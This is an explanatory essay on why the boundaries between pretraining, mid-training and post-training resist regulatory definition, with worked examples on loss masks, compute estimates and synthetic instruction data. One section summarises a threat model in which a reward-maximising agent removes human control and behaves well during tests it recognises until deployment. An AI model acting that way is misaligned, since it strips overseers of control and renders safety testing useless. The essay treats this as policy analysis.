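# Why the boundary between pretraining, mid-training and post-training resists regulatory definition

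## How a language model is trained to act, and why some rules single out one phase

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in a sequence of phases. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant or an agent, which uses tools to work through tasks in many steps. Many developers now run a phase called mid-training between the two. Some proposals to keep AI systems from becoming autonomous agents call for restricting or inspecting only one part of this sequence, usually the reinforcement learning or fine-tuning near the end. Such a rule works only if someone can say where one phase ends and the next begins. The earlier phases have also begun to include data that teaches a model to act.

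### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, and a rare word is often several. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it computes. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in real text. This lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is about 0.69. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

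Software produces text by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating. A next-token predictor can operate tools because commands to a computer and the computer's replies are also text. The surrounding software scans the model's output for a tool call in an agreed format, runs it, and adds the result to the text for the model to continue from.

### One bug through the whole sequence

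Suppose a function that reads dates crashes on 29 February, and someone wants it fixed. Each phase of training presents material about such a bug in a different form.

A pretraining corpus might hold, in separate places, the source file with the faulty function, a tutorial on leap years and a forum thread of complaints about date libraries, and the model learns to predict every token of all three. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for an openly released model with 32 billion parameters, which was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing text. Given the first half of a date function, it will write a plausible second half, but it has had little practice at carrying out requests. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) add in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining corpora usually contain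 almost no agent interactions, and that developers typically pretrain on stretches of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, too short for most whole code repositories.

Mid-training usually keeps next-token prediction and changes the data. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens for it, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and they included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA designed their recipe for coding agents. About 41% of its tokens come from pull requests (proposed code changes, often with the bug report that prompted them), 20% from whole repositories, 20% from replayed pretraining data and 10% from recordings of agents at work. In this phase, the date bug appears in one long document containing the project's files, the complaint about 29 February, and the patch that fixed the bug.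 Developers disagree on where mid-training belongs, and NVIDIA's model report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes it in the chapter on pretraining.

In the usual account, post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. For the date bug, the instruction is a request to fix the crash, and the response may be a short answer with corrected code or a complete record of an agent finding and fixing the fault. Olmo 3 then adds a step, direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

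In reinforcement learning (RL), the model gets the broken repository and the instruction, but no answer, and produces several complete attempts, called rollouts. A program runs the project's tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 16 rollouts for each of its terminal tasks. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before any rescaling.

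In earlier RL for chatbots, each episode was a single scored response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) defines agentic RL by its longer episodes, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. Training then maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the date bug, all of the reward can come from the final test result, and the algorithm has to spread the credit over every file the model opened on the way.

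### An agent trajectory and its loss mask

An agent trajectory is a record of an agent's work, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and the tools' replies. The table below shows a short, invented trajectory for the date bug. The last two columns show which parts the model has to predict under two common settings.

| Part of the record | Content | Mask in ordinary SFT | Mask in ordinary pretraining |
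|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The date reader crashes on 29 February. Fix it. | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning and tool call | Probably the leap-year check. Open dates.py. | 1 | 1 |
| Tool's reply | return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 == 0 or year % 400 == 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning and tool call | The century test is inverted. Change the second == to != and run the tests. | 1 | 1 |
| Tool's reply | 12 passed | 0 | 1 |
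| Final answer | Fixed. The function had treated 2024 as a common year. | 1 | 1 |

The loss mask is this column of zeros and ones. With mᵢ as the mask for token yᵢ, the training loss is

L = − Σ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | all earlier tokens) ÷ Σ mᵢ

A token with mask 0 drops out of both sums but stays in the context, so the model can still use "12 passed" when it predicts the final answer. *ACC* (2026) points out that a token in a tool's reply therefore affects the parameters only through the unmasked tokens that come after it. Developers use the same mask in RL. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, applies it so that the model learns when and how to inspect a database instead of memorizing the rows that came back.

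The standard reason for masking tool replies is that a model trained to predict them learns to make them up. It may write "12 passed" without running the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the loss keeps falling smoothly while this happens, so a developer who looks only at the loss curve will miss it.

Studies disagree on how much the mask matters. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained one model twice on 100 billion tokens, with and without tool replies in the loss, and then gave both versions identical SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the masked version solved 37.8% of tasks and the unmasked one 27.5%. These were single runs, but the gap is far larger than the one or two points they attribute to noise. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues got different results with smaller models in SFT, where tool replies made up about 45% of the tokens. Unmasking them changed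 little at first. After the same RL, the unmasked 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the masked one. At 8 billion parameters, the unmasked model did worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when allowed sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). Developers choose whether to use the mask, and the best choice seems to depend on what training follows.

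The data also does not determine whether a loss mask is applied. Pretraining typically applies none, as Singhal and colleagues note, so it is unclear how to treat tool replies in any trajectories added at that stage. In their own mid-training, they masked the replies as they would in SFT.

### Counting training compute

Several rules use the amount of computation as a trigger. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A widely used estimate is

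training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much again.

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took an estimated 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A mid-training run of 100 billion tokens on the same model adds about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and gets about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. An example in the European Commission's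 guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, also matches the formula. It puts a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. First, many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the active parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, so using the total would inflate the estimate tenfold. Second, the formula leaves out the compute used in RL to generate rollouts before the model can learn from them. Time gives a rough cross-check on how the phases compare. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for everything up to the end of long-context training, which follows mid-training, and about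 9 days for post-training, in which they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

### Why some authors want to restrict agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, makes the best-known case for banning long-term planning agents. A long-term planning agent is, roughly, an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the central example.

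Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that if an agent is very good at maximizing its reward, people who can withhold that reward or switch the agent off are a threat to the reward. A plan that removes their control scores higher than one that leaves it in place, provided the agent has an opportunity to carry it out. Nobody can safely test for this by giving a dangerous agent a real chance to escape. A simulated chance works only while the agent cannot tell the difference, because an agent that can tell has reason to behave well until deployment. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that years of successful tests on weaker agents would therefore be no evidence about agents able to recognize a test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should put stringent controls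 on the resources needed to build them.

Much depends on the first step, which is whether the systems developers build maximize reward in the relevant sense. In the interview, Cohen was guarded about this. He called current chatbots a "kind of unholy hybrid" because they are technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and their strength comes from imitating human text. He also granted that the definition covers some harmless systems, but defended the overreach by saying that nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from harmful ones.

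On its face, this proposal restricts a kind of system regardless of the method that produced it, so it does not restrict RL as such. Cohen has himself proposed an RL agent that works in a sealed room and gets reward only for what happens before the door opens, which gives it no incentive to influence the world outside. But a system's plans and goals are hard to verify externally, so the proposal needs proxies. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might show the dangerous capabilities. Osogami observes that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. A database summary of the article also lists mandatory reporting and production controls. In the interview, Cohen added estimates of the "training regime" such an agent would require, and said that regulators could exempt systems that purely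 imitate humans. Under those additions, regulators would use the training method as evidence of what kind of system someone is building.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of AI rather than a ban. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and hardly any way to act. It would generate explanations of data and estimate the probability that an answer is true. They suggest it could also serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI agents.

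This too is a restriction on a kind of system, though the paper also takes firm positions on training methods. It says that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and typically becomes so through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which seems to place some of the danger in post-training. It also warns against imitation itself, because the people who wrote the training text had goals, some of them bad, and a model that imitates them may pick those up. And someone can use even an untuned model as an agent by writing a goal into its prompt and acting on its output. Michael Cohen also co-wrote this paper, which expresses noticeably more concern about pure imitators than he did in the interview. Its long-term plan is to train from scratch with a new objective, avoiding both RL and imitation. Its short-term plan is to fine-tune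 an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which a blanket limit on fine-tuning would cover.

Neither group draws its line between phases. Phases become relevant when someone has to turn the worry into a rule, because a rule needs something to inspect. Developers already divide their work into phases, and the standard account of post-training makes the later ones seem the right ones to monitor. Zhang, Geng and colleagues call RL the "critical mechanism" that turns planning, tool use and memory into robust agentic behaviour. If pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training supplies agency, a regulator can limit only post-training, and society keeps capable models that do not act by themselves. The limits in one draft international agreement on superintelligence depend on the training phase.

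### The evasion argument

Now suppose a rule of this type is in force, and it restricts RL and fine-tuning on agentic tasks. A developer takes the trajectories it had meant for SFT, the repair of the date bug among them, and mixes them into the mid-training or pretraining corpus. The regulated phase shrinks or disappears, and the developer still ends up with an agent. Critics conclude that the rule would not stop anyone who wanted to get around it. That conclusion rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

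1. The rule's wording lets a developer place agentic data outside the regulated phase.
2. The model still gains the agentic ability when the data comes in there.
3. The move costs the developer little enough to be worthwhile.
4. An inspector would not notice the move, or would notice it and have no ground to object.

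## Order, size and learning rate as marks of a phase

Whether a developer can get around a rule's wording depends on how the rule defines a phase. The simplest definitions use when the training happened, how many tokens it used, and its learning rate, all of which a training log would normally contain. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and developers change it on a schedule over a run. Researchers who have tried to define mid-training use all three, usually in combination.

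### Where the term came from

Developers were doing something like mid-training before they had a name for it. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (March 2024) describes models of 1.8 to 20 billion parameters that were trained in three parts. The first took about 90% of the steps and used texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the second mixed in texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, and the third used "capability-specific enhancement data". The developers called all three parts pretraining.

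OpenAI used the newer term, "mid-training", on 4 April 2024 in a product announcement, *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*. The company described a case-law model it had made with Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. It had added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data and changed every step of training, "from domain-specific mid-training to customizing post-training processes". OpenAI did not explain the term, and in a thread on its developer forum, *Blog post of April2024*, a reader quoted the passage and asked what mid-training was.

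In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeat a report that the term "mid-training" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but the April announcement is older. An undated OpenAI advertisement, *Research Scientist, Mid-training*, describes a team whose work includes "activities classically associated with both pre-training and post-training", and lists GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o among the models the team contributed to. The word therefore seems to have named a team at OpenAI that worked on both pretraining and post-training, and not necessarily a phase between them. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* now calls mid-training a "routine, if mysterious" step.

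### Four working definitions

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and adopt a working one: "any intermediate phase between training stages", which in their case means between pretraining and post-training. They add that the datasets typically shrink from phase to phase,

|D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|

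where the three terms are the sizes of the pretraining, mid-training and post-training datasets.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls mid-training "the critical bridge between general pre-training and post-training stages", with "intermediate computational demands and targeted large-scale data utilization". Another survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), calls it a "crucial continuation stage between general pre-training and task-specific supervised fine-tuning", in which models go through "multiple annealing-style phases". Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

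Wang and colleagues define mid-training as a stage that has compute and data needs "intermediate between pre-training and post-training" and that pursues particular aims by substantially changing the data. They say in a footnote that they are writing "in the absence of a precise or widely agreed-upon definition".

All four definitions put mid-training between the other two phases. Wang and colleagues and Tu and colleagues make intermediate size part of the definition, while Liu and colleagues only expect it, and Mo and colleagues give more weight to the learning rate. None of the definitions contains a number, so none could settle a disputed case. Tu and colleagues call the concept "empirically valuable yet theoretically nebulous". Phi-3.5's developers use the term for adding multilingual and long-context data, Yi-Lightning's for a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and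 OLMo 2's for a falling learning rate combined with a new data mix.

Continual pretraining is further next-token training of an already pretrained model, and the line between it and mid-training is no firmer. Tu and colleagues say that continual pretraining adds domain data "without regard to original optimizer states or distribution preservation", while mid-training keeps some of the old data and continues from the old learning rate. Liu and colleagues treat continual pretraining as the limiting case of mid-training, in which the share of general data falls to zero. On that reading, removing the last 1% of general text from a mid-training stage would turn it into continual pretraining. They concede that in practice both often amount to more next-token prediction.

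### Order

A definition of mid-training as the stage between pretraining and post-training is only as clear as the definitions of those two stages. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes mid-training in its chapter on pretraining and counts it as part of making the base model, the model that exists before post-training. After mid-training comes a step called "Continued Pre-Training", which switches the model to a form of attention that needs less computation, in which each token draws on a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. This step took 1,000 training steps, each on 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens, or about 2.8 billion tokens in total. It then used another 20 billion tokens with the data and settings of mid-training, so the same data appears under both names.

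Meta's *CWM* (2025) shows how a label could decide a legal case. CWM is a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta mid-trained on trajectories from a Python interpreter and from agents working in isolated software environments. Meta released three checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), taken after mid-training, SFT and RL. They are named cwm-pretrain, cwm-sft and cwm. By elimination, cwm-pretrain is the mid-trained checkpoint, which has already learned from a large amount of agent behaviour. Terminology is looser still in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which refers to essentially the same step as mid-training, continued pretraining and agentic pretraining.

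Better labels would not remove the difficulty, because anyone who has a model's parameters can train it again. Wang and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a base model that Meta had finished pretraining and released, and trained it on another 220 billion tokens. They treated the model as being in the middle of its training. A third group could take a fully post-trained model and run next-token prediction on it again, and it would then be unclear which stage falls "between" pretraining and post-training.

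The order of phases is also unclear across generations of models. The Qwen team used a post-trained model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, to produce the agent trajectories for Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training. Before its own post-training, the new model therefore learns from behaviour that the older model acquired in post-training.

A regulator could require each developer to declare one checkpoint as the end of pretraining. That would set a definite boundary, but the developer would choose where it falls. Under CWM's naming, or GLM-5's idea of a base model, the checkpoint would come after the model had trained on the agentic data.

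### Size

Mid-training varies too much in size for a rule to define it by a token count. Liu and colleagues cite models in which it makes up from 2% to 20% of all training. The range in absolute terms is much wider. GLM-5's mid-training used 1.55 trillion tokens, in steps of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion, after a general pretraining of 27 trillion. Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training used "trillions of tokens", with about 600 billion of them available from whole code repositories. By contrast, Mo and colleagues list 1 trillion tokens for the entire general pretraining of MiniCPM, a family of small models. They also list 7.5 trillion tokens of further training as MiniMax-M1's annealing stage, more than the general pretraining of several other models in the same table.

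A relative limit, such as "smaller than the pretraining that came before", is also hard to apply. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes a European model that its developers planned to train on 3 trillion tokens. After doing so, they decided to train it on 3 trillion more. Liu and colleagues' own experiments don't follow the order of sizes in their definition. They introduced code 12.6 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion, so what they call mid-training lasted about nine times as long as the pretraining before it. Code made up 20% of the mixture, or about 23 billion tokens, which is also more than the pretraining.

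Token counts are also a poor guide to compute. The table estimates compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (active parameters for mixture-of-experts models) and D is the number of training tokens. This estimate omits the extra compute for attention over long sequences, so the figures for GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next are somewhat low.

| Model | Stage, in the developer's words | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
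|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Mid-training | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 3 billion active | Mid-training | "Trillions" | 1.8 × 10²² per trillion |
| Teuken, 7 billion | Continued pre-training | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | All of pretraining | Up to 2.6 trillion | Up to 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GLM-5, 40 billion active | Mid-training | 1.55 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |

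A trillion tokens of Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training took slightly less compute than the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's. GLM-5's mid-training took more compute than the whole pretraining of the largest InternLM2 model. Ranking these stages by tokens would give a different order from ranking them by FLOP, and no threshold in either unit would put the mid-training runs on one side and the pretraining run on the other.

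A size threshold might catch all continued training, but only if it were very low. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) tested one continual pretraining recipe at three lengths. Average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.0% after 100 billion tokens, 56.1% after 300 billion and 56.8% after 1 trillion, so more than three-quarters of the gain came in the first tenth of the tokens. A developer could therefore stop early to stay under a higher threshold and lose little accuracy, at least on general benchmarks like these.

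Size is also a circular test, because an inspector must know where a phase begins and ends before counting its tokens. GLM-5's mid-training could be counted as one phase of 1.55 trillion tokens or as three phases, the smallest of 50 billion. Published counts are not always reliable either. Mo and colleagues give the final annealing of Llama 3 405B as 40 million tokens in their text and 40 billion in their table.

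### Learning rate

The learning rate looks more promising, because it is a number that the training software sets at every step. In its simplest form, one step of training is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

where θ stands for the parameters, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate. Developers raise η from zero over a short warm-up, because large early steps can destabilize training. Later they lower it. Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting, and small ones let the parameters settle.

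For years the usual way of lowering the rate was a cosine curve:

ηₜ = η_end + ½ (η_peak − η_end) (1 + cos(πt/S))

where S is the number of steps in the decay. A newer schedule, Warmup-Stable-Decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. MiniCPM's developers introduced it, and they used the quick decay to bring in their best data. According to Tu and colleagues, they trained for 1 trillion tokens at a constant rate and then for 20 billion with an exponential decay. Mo and colleagues add that the mixture in this last part included data of the kind developers use for SFT. Many others now time their best data to a falling rate. If everyone did, an inspector could read the start of mid-training off a graph.

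Several well-documented models do not fit this pattern. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), the predecessor of GLM-5, the developers lowered the learning rate along a single cosine curve from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ "until the end of mid-training". The curve is smooth throughout, so it does not show where mid-training began. In early experiments, the team had found that Warmup-Stable-Decay did worse on general benchmarks.

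The learning rate can also drop sharply within what developers call a single phase. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports training a small model for European languages at a rate of 0.0025 for 40,000 steps, then cutting the rate to 0.0005 because improvement had slowed. The cut came about 6% of the way into a run of 715,000 steps. Over the last 10% of the run, the rate fell to zero and the share of high-quality data rose to 30%. The paper calls the whole run pretraining. A rule that dated mid-training from the first sharp drop would classify about 94% of the run as mid-training.

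The learning rate sometimes goes back up. Tu and colleagues list a 3-billion-parameter Apple model whose rate fell to 5 × 10⁻⁵ over 6.3 trillion tokens, then rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fell again over another trillion. Wang and colleagues kept the rate constant for the first 200 billion tokens of their mid-training and lowered it only for the last 20 billion. In the extra step after GLM-5's mid-training, the rate reached 5 × 10⁻³, twenty times GLM-4.5's peak, but in the standard recipe only the small new component that selects tokens is training at that point, not the whole model.

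For the second 3 trillion tokens of training, the Teuken developers compared three learning-rate schedules: raising the rate back to its old maximum, raising it to a quarter of that maximum, and letting it keep falling to 5% of the maximum. They chose the last because it gave the lowest training loss. If they had chosen either of the others, the training log would have shown a clear second phase, even though their purpose would have been the same.

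A developer may even get a better model by removing the learning rate decay that would mark a phase. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training data, varying only the learning rate schedules. They then gave each model SFT and averaged its scores on three benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Models whose rate stayed constant through both pretraining and mid-training scored best, beating the best alternative with a decay by 0.8 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger, although they had looked slightly worse before SFT. Yano and colleagues attribute this to the constant rate leaving the parameters in a flatter region of the loss, where later training can change them more easily.

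These are small gains on small models, and the experiments did not include RL. But regulators need to know how much performance a developer would lose by training without a decay, and in these experiments skipping the decay improved performance after SFT.

### Two developers, the same tokens

Suppose two developers train identical models on the same 10 trillion tokens, of which 100 billion are agent trajectories. Developer A trains on 9.5 trillion tokens of general text, then runs a separate final stage on the remaining 500 billion, one-fifth of which are trajectories. Developer B shuffles all the data together, so trajectories make up 1% of it throughout. Both train on next-token prediction with the same loss mask, then apply the same supervised fine-tuning.

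A and B differ in order, because A has an intermediate phase in Liu and colleagues' sense and B has only pretraining. They differ formally in size, since A has a stage of 500 billion tokens and B has no such stage to measure, although both models were trained on the same number of agentic tokens. Their learning rates need not differ. Both can follow the same cosine curve, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which changed the data but not the schedule. A rule that covered "training on agentic data after pretraining" would therefore apply to A but not to B.

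The two models would probably turn out different, because the order of the data affects what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters, varying when they introduced code and how much of the mixture it made up. When they introduced code early, a share of 80% gave the lowest loss on code after fine-tuning. When they introduced it after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%.

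They also compared a mixture containing 20% code from near the start with a switch to only code after 83 billion tokens. For the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on code after fine-tuning was 2.134 with the early mixture, 2.219 with the late switch and 2.314 with no code stage. Loss on general text was 5.079 with the early mixture and 5.369 with the late switch. If both runs went to the full 128 billion tokens, as the set-up implies, the late switch used about 45 billion tokens of code, compared with 23 billion for the early mixture, and still had higher losses.

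These models are tiny, and code is not the same as agent trajectories, but the results give no reason to assume that B, whom the rule does not cover, ends up with the weaker agent. Most of the evidence for a separate last stage compares it with having no such stage, not with spreading the same tokens through pretraining. Singhal and colleagues, for example, make the first comparison when they report that 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised a large model from 72.9% to 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

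B faces a practical obstacle because many agent trajectories are too long for the short sequences of early pretraining. If B cuts them into pieces, as InternLM2's developers did with long texts, a command may end up in one piece and its result in another. To avoid this, B would have to train on long sequences throughout, which takes more compute. GLM-5's developers extended the sequence length only in mid-training, from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 in steps, and raised the share of synthetic agent trajectories in the later steps. A's arrangement is therefore the natural one for long trajectories, although B's is easy to use when they are short.

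A regulator has one good reason to care about the difference, which is that a separate stage makes agentic training feasible for many more people. A's last stage is 5% of the run, and somebody else could carry it out on a base model that A had released, as Wang and colleagues did with Llama. B's arrangement requires the whole run. This is a reason to watch separate stages closely, but not to exempt B, whose model has learned from the same 100 billion tokens of agent behaviour.

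Most real runs lie between the two. Yi-Lightning's developers raised the share of high-quality data gradually during annealing. A developer could likewise raise the share of trajectories from 0.1% at the start of a run to 20% at the end, and no single step would mark the start of mid-training. A regulator would have to pick a percentage, and the rule would then depend on what is in the data.

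## Kind of data as a mark of a phase: instruction pairs and synthetic textbooks

The standard account of training separates the phases by data as well as by order. Pretraining uses raw text that people wrote for one another, and post-training uses task examples that somebody prepared for the model. A rule based on this difference would treat developers A and B alike, because they train on the same tokens. But it works only if the two kinds of data stay distinguishable, and developers have been blending them since at least 2023.

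### From web page to exercise sheet

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) describe an inexpensive way to turn ordinary web text into task examples. They first built an "instruction synthesizer", a model that writes questions and answers about a given passage. To do this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model, on existing datasets in which each passage already comes with tasks, many of them reading comprehension datasets. They computed the loss only on the instructions and responses, so the synthesizer learned to write pairs and not passages. Each training sequence held several passages from the same dataset, which taught the synthesizer to follow the format of the earlier pairs.

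They then ran the synthesizer on web text, and it wrote about five pairs per text, each around 52 tokens long. In later rounds they put texts and pairs from earlier rounds before each new text, and the synthesizer continued in the same style. A single GPU could process about a billion tokens of web text in a day.

In the last step, Cheng and colleagues used templates to vary the wording of the instructions and attach the pairs to their text, then joined the results of successive rounds into one long document. They trained new models on these documents by next-token prediction, with no loss mask. The table shows the start of such a document, with invented content. Its last three columns give the mask that each part would have in three kinds of training.

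| Part of the document | Content | Tuning a synthesizer | Instruction Pre-Training | Ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, but a century year must also divide by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction | Was 1900 a leap year? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response | No. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instruction | How many days did February 2000 have? Options: 28, 29. Let's think step by step. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
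| Response | 2000 divides by 400, so it was a leap year. Therefore, the answer is 29. | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A second web text would follow, with questions in the same format. The words are the same in all three columns, so an inspector who found this document in a developer's files could not tell which phase it was meant for.

For pretraining from scratch, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 million web texts at random, about 100 billion tokens, and converted a fifth of them into 200 million instruction pairs, or roughly 10 billion tokens. For continual pretraining, they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B further on either biomedical abstracts or financial news, converting all of the text. The table compares raw text with the same text plus pairs, at equal numbers of training tokens. The scores are averages over nine general benchmarks for the models trained from scratch and over five specialist benchmarks for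 Llama.

| Experiment | Before (%) | After raw text (%) | After text with pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters, from scratch, 100 billion tokens | – | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch, 100 billion tokens | – | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, biomedicine, about 1 billion tokens | 53.6 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, finance, about 1 billion tokens | 70.1 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

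In models trained from scratch, the pairs added between one and one and a half points. This modest gain does not seem to come from the synthesizer's own training data. A 500-million-parameter model trained on raw text mixed with those datasets, without the generated pairs, averaged 44.4%, slightly worse than one trained on raw text alone. A model of the same size trained with the pairs came within half a point of Pythia-1B, which has twice the parameters and trained on three times the tokens.

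The Llama results look more impressive, and in finance the 8-billion-parameter model outscored Llama 3 70B, which averaged 71.9%. But most of the finance gain over raw text comes from one benchmark of questions about financial reports, where the score rose from 62.9% to 74.6%. On these benchmarks, the specialist text helped only when it had questions attached. Both versions of the Llama training also included general instructions, and when Cheng and colleagues removed the specialist text and kept only those instructions, the model averaged 58.6% in biomedicine and 73.3% in finance, slightly better than with instructions and raw specialist text together.

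Cheng and colleagues gave two of their 500-million-parameter models the same instruction tuning, and the one pretrained on instruction pairs improved faster on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They suggest that this kind of pretraining could greatly reduce how much fine-tuning a model needs. If so, work that a phase-based rule places in post-training has moved into pretraining.

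In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) leave out the raw documents. They collected about 18 million real questions and requests from chat logs, forums and search engines, and turned them into templates with blanks. Software matches each web document with templates that fit it, and a small model fills the blanks and picks out an answer, at least 80% of which must be excerpted from the document. This produced more than a billion pairs. They then trained models from scratch on only these pairs, using what they call the instruction-tuning objective. These models gave better free-form answers than models trained with standard pretraining on the same number of tokens or on Cheng and colleagues' pairs. The researchers still call this pretraining, and no other training comes before it, but the data and the objective are those of instruction tuning.

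### Textbooks written by a model

Microsoft's phi series began with a different complaint, that most code on the web is poor material for learning to program. It depends on files the reader can't see, or it only sets constants and configures buttons. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to train a small model on the equivalent of a good textbook. Their model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python functions.

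The data came in three sets. For the first, GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code samples by their educational value for a beginner, and a small classifier trained on those ratings picked 6 billion tokens out of some 35 billion. The second was a set of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, just under a billion tokens. A model given the same prompt repeatedly produces much the same textbook, so each prompt specified a different topic and audience. The third set, also by GPT-3.5, held about 880,000 exercises, or 180 million tokens, each consisting of a description of a function followed by the code that implements it.

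The main test was HumanEval, which has 164 problems of just this form. After training on the filtered code and the textbooks, the model solved 29%. After further training on the exercises, it solved 50.6%, more than several models over ten times its size. Experiments on models with 350 million parameters measured each contribution separately. A model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2%. Filtering the code raised the score to 17.7%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and adding the exercises, which were less than 3% of the data, raised it to 45%.

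Gunasekar and colleagues call the first two sets pretraining data and the exercises finetuning data. Yet the same model wrote the textbooks and the exercises, and training on both used the same next-token loss. The settings that changed were ordinary ones such as batch size and learning rate.

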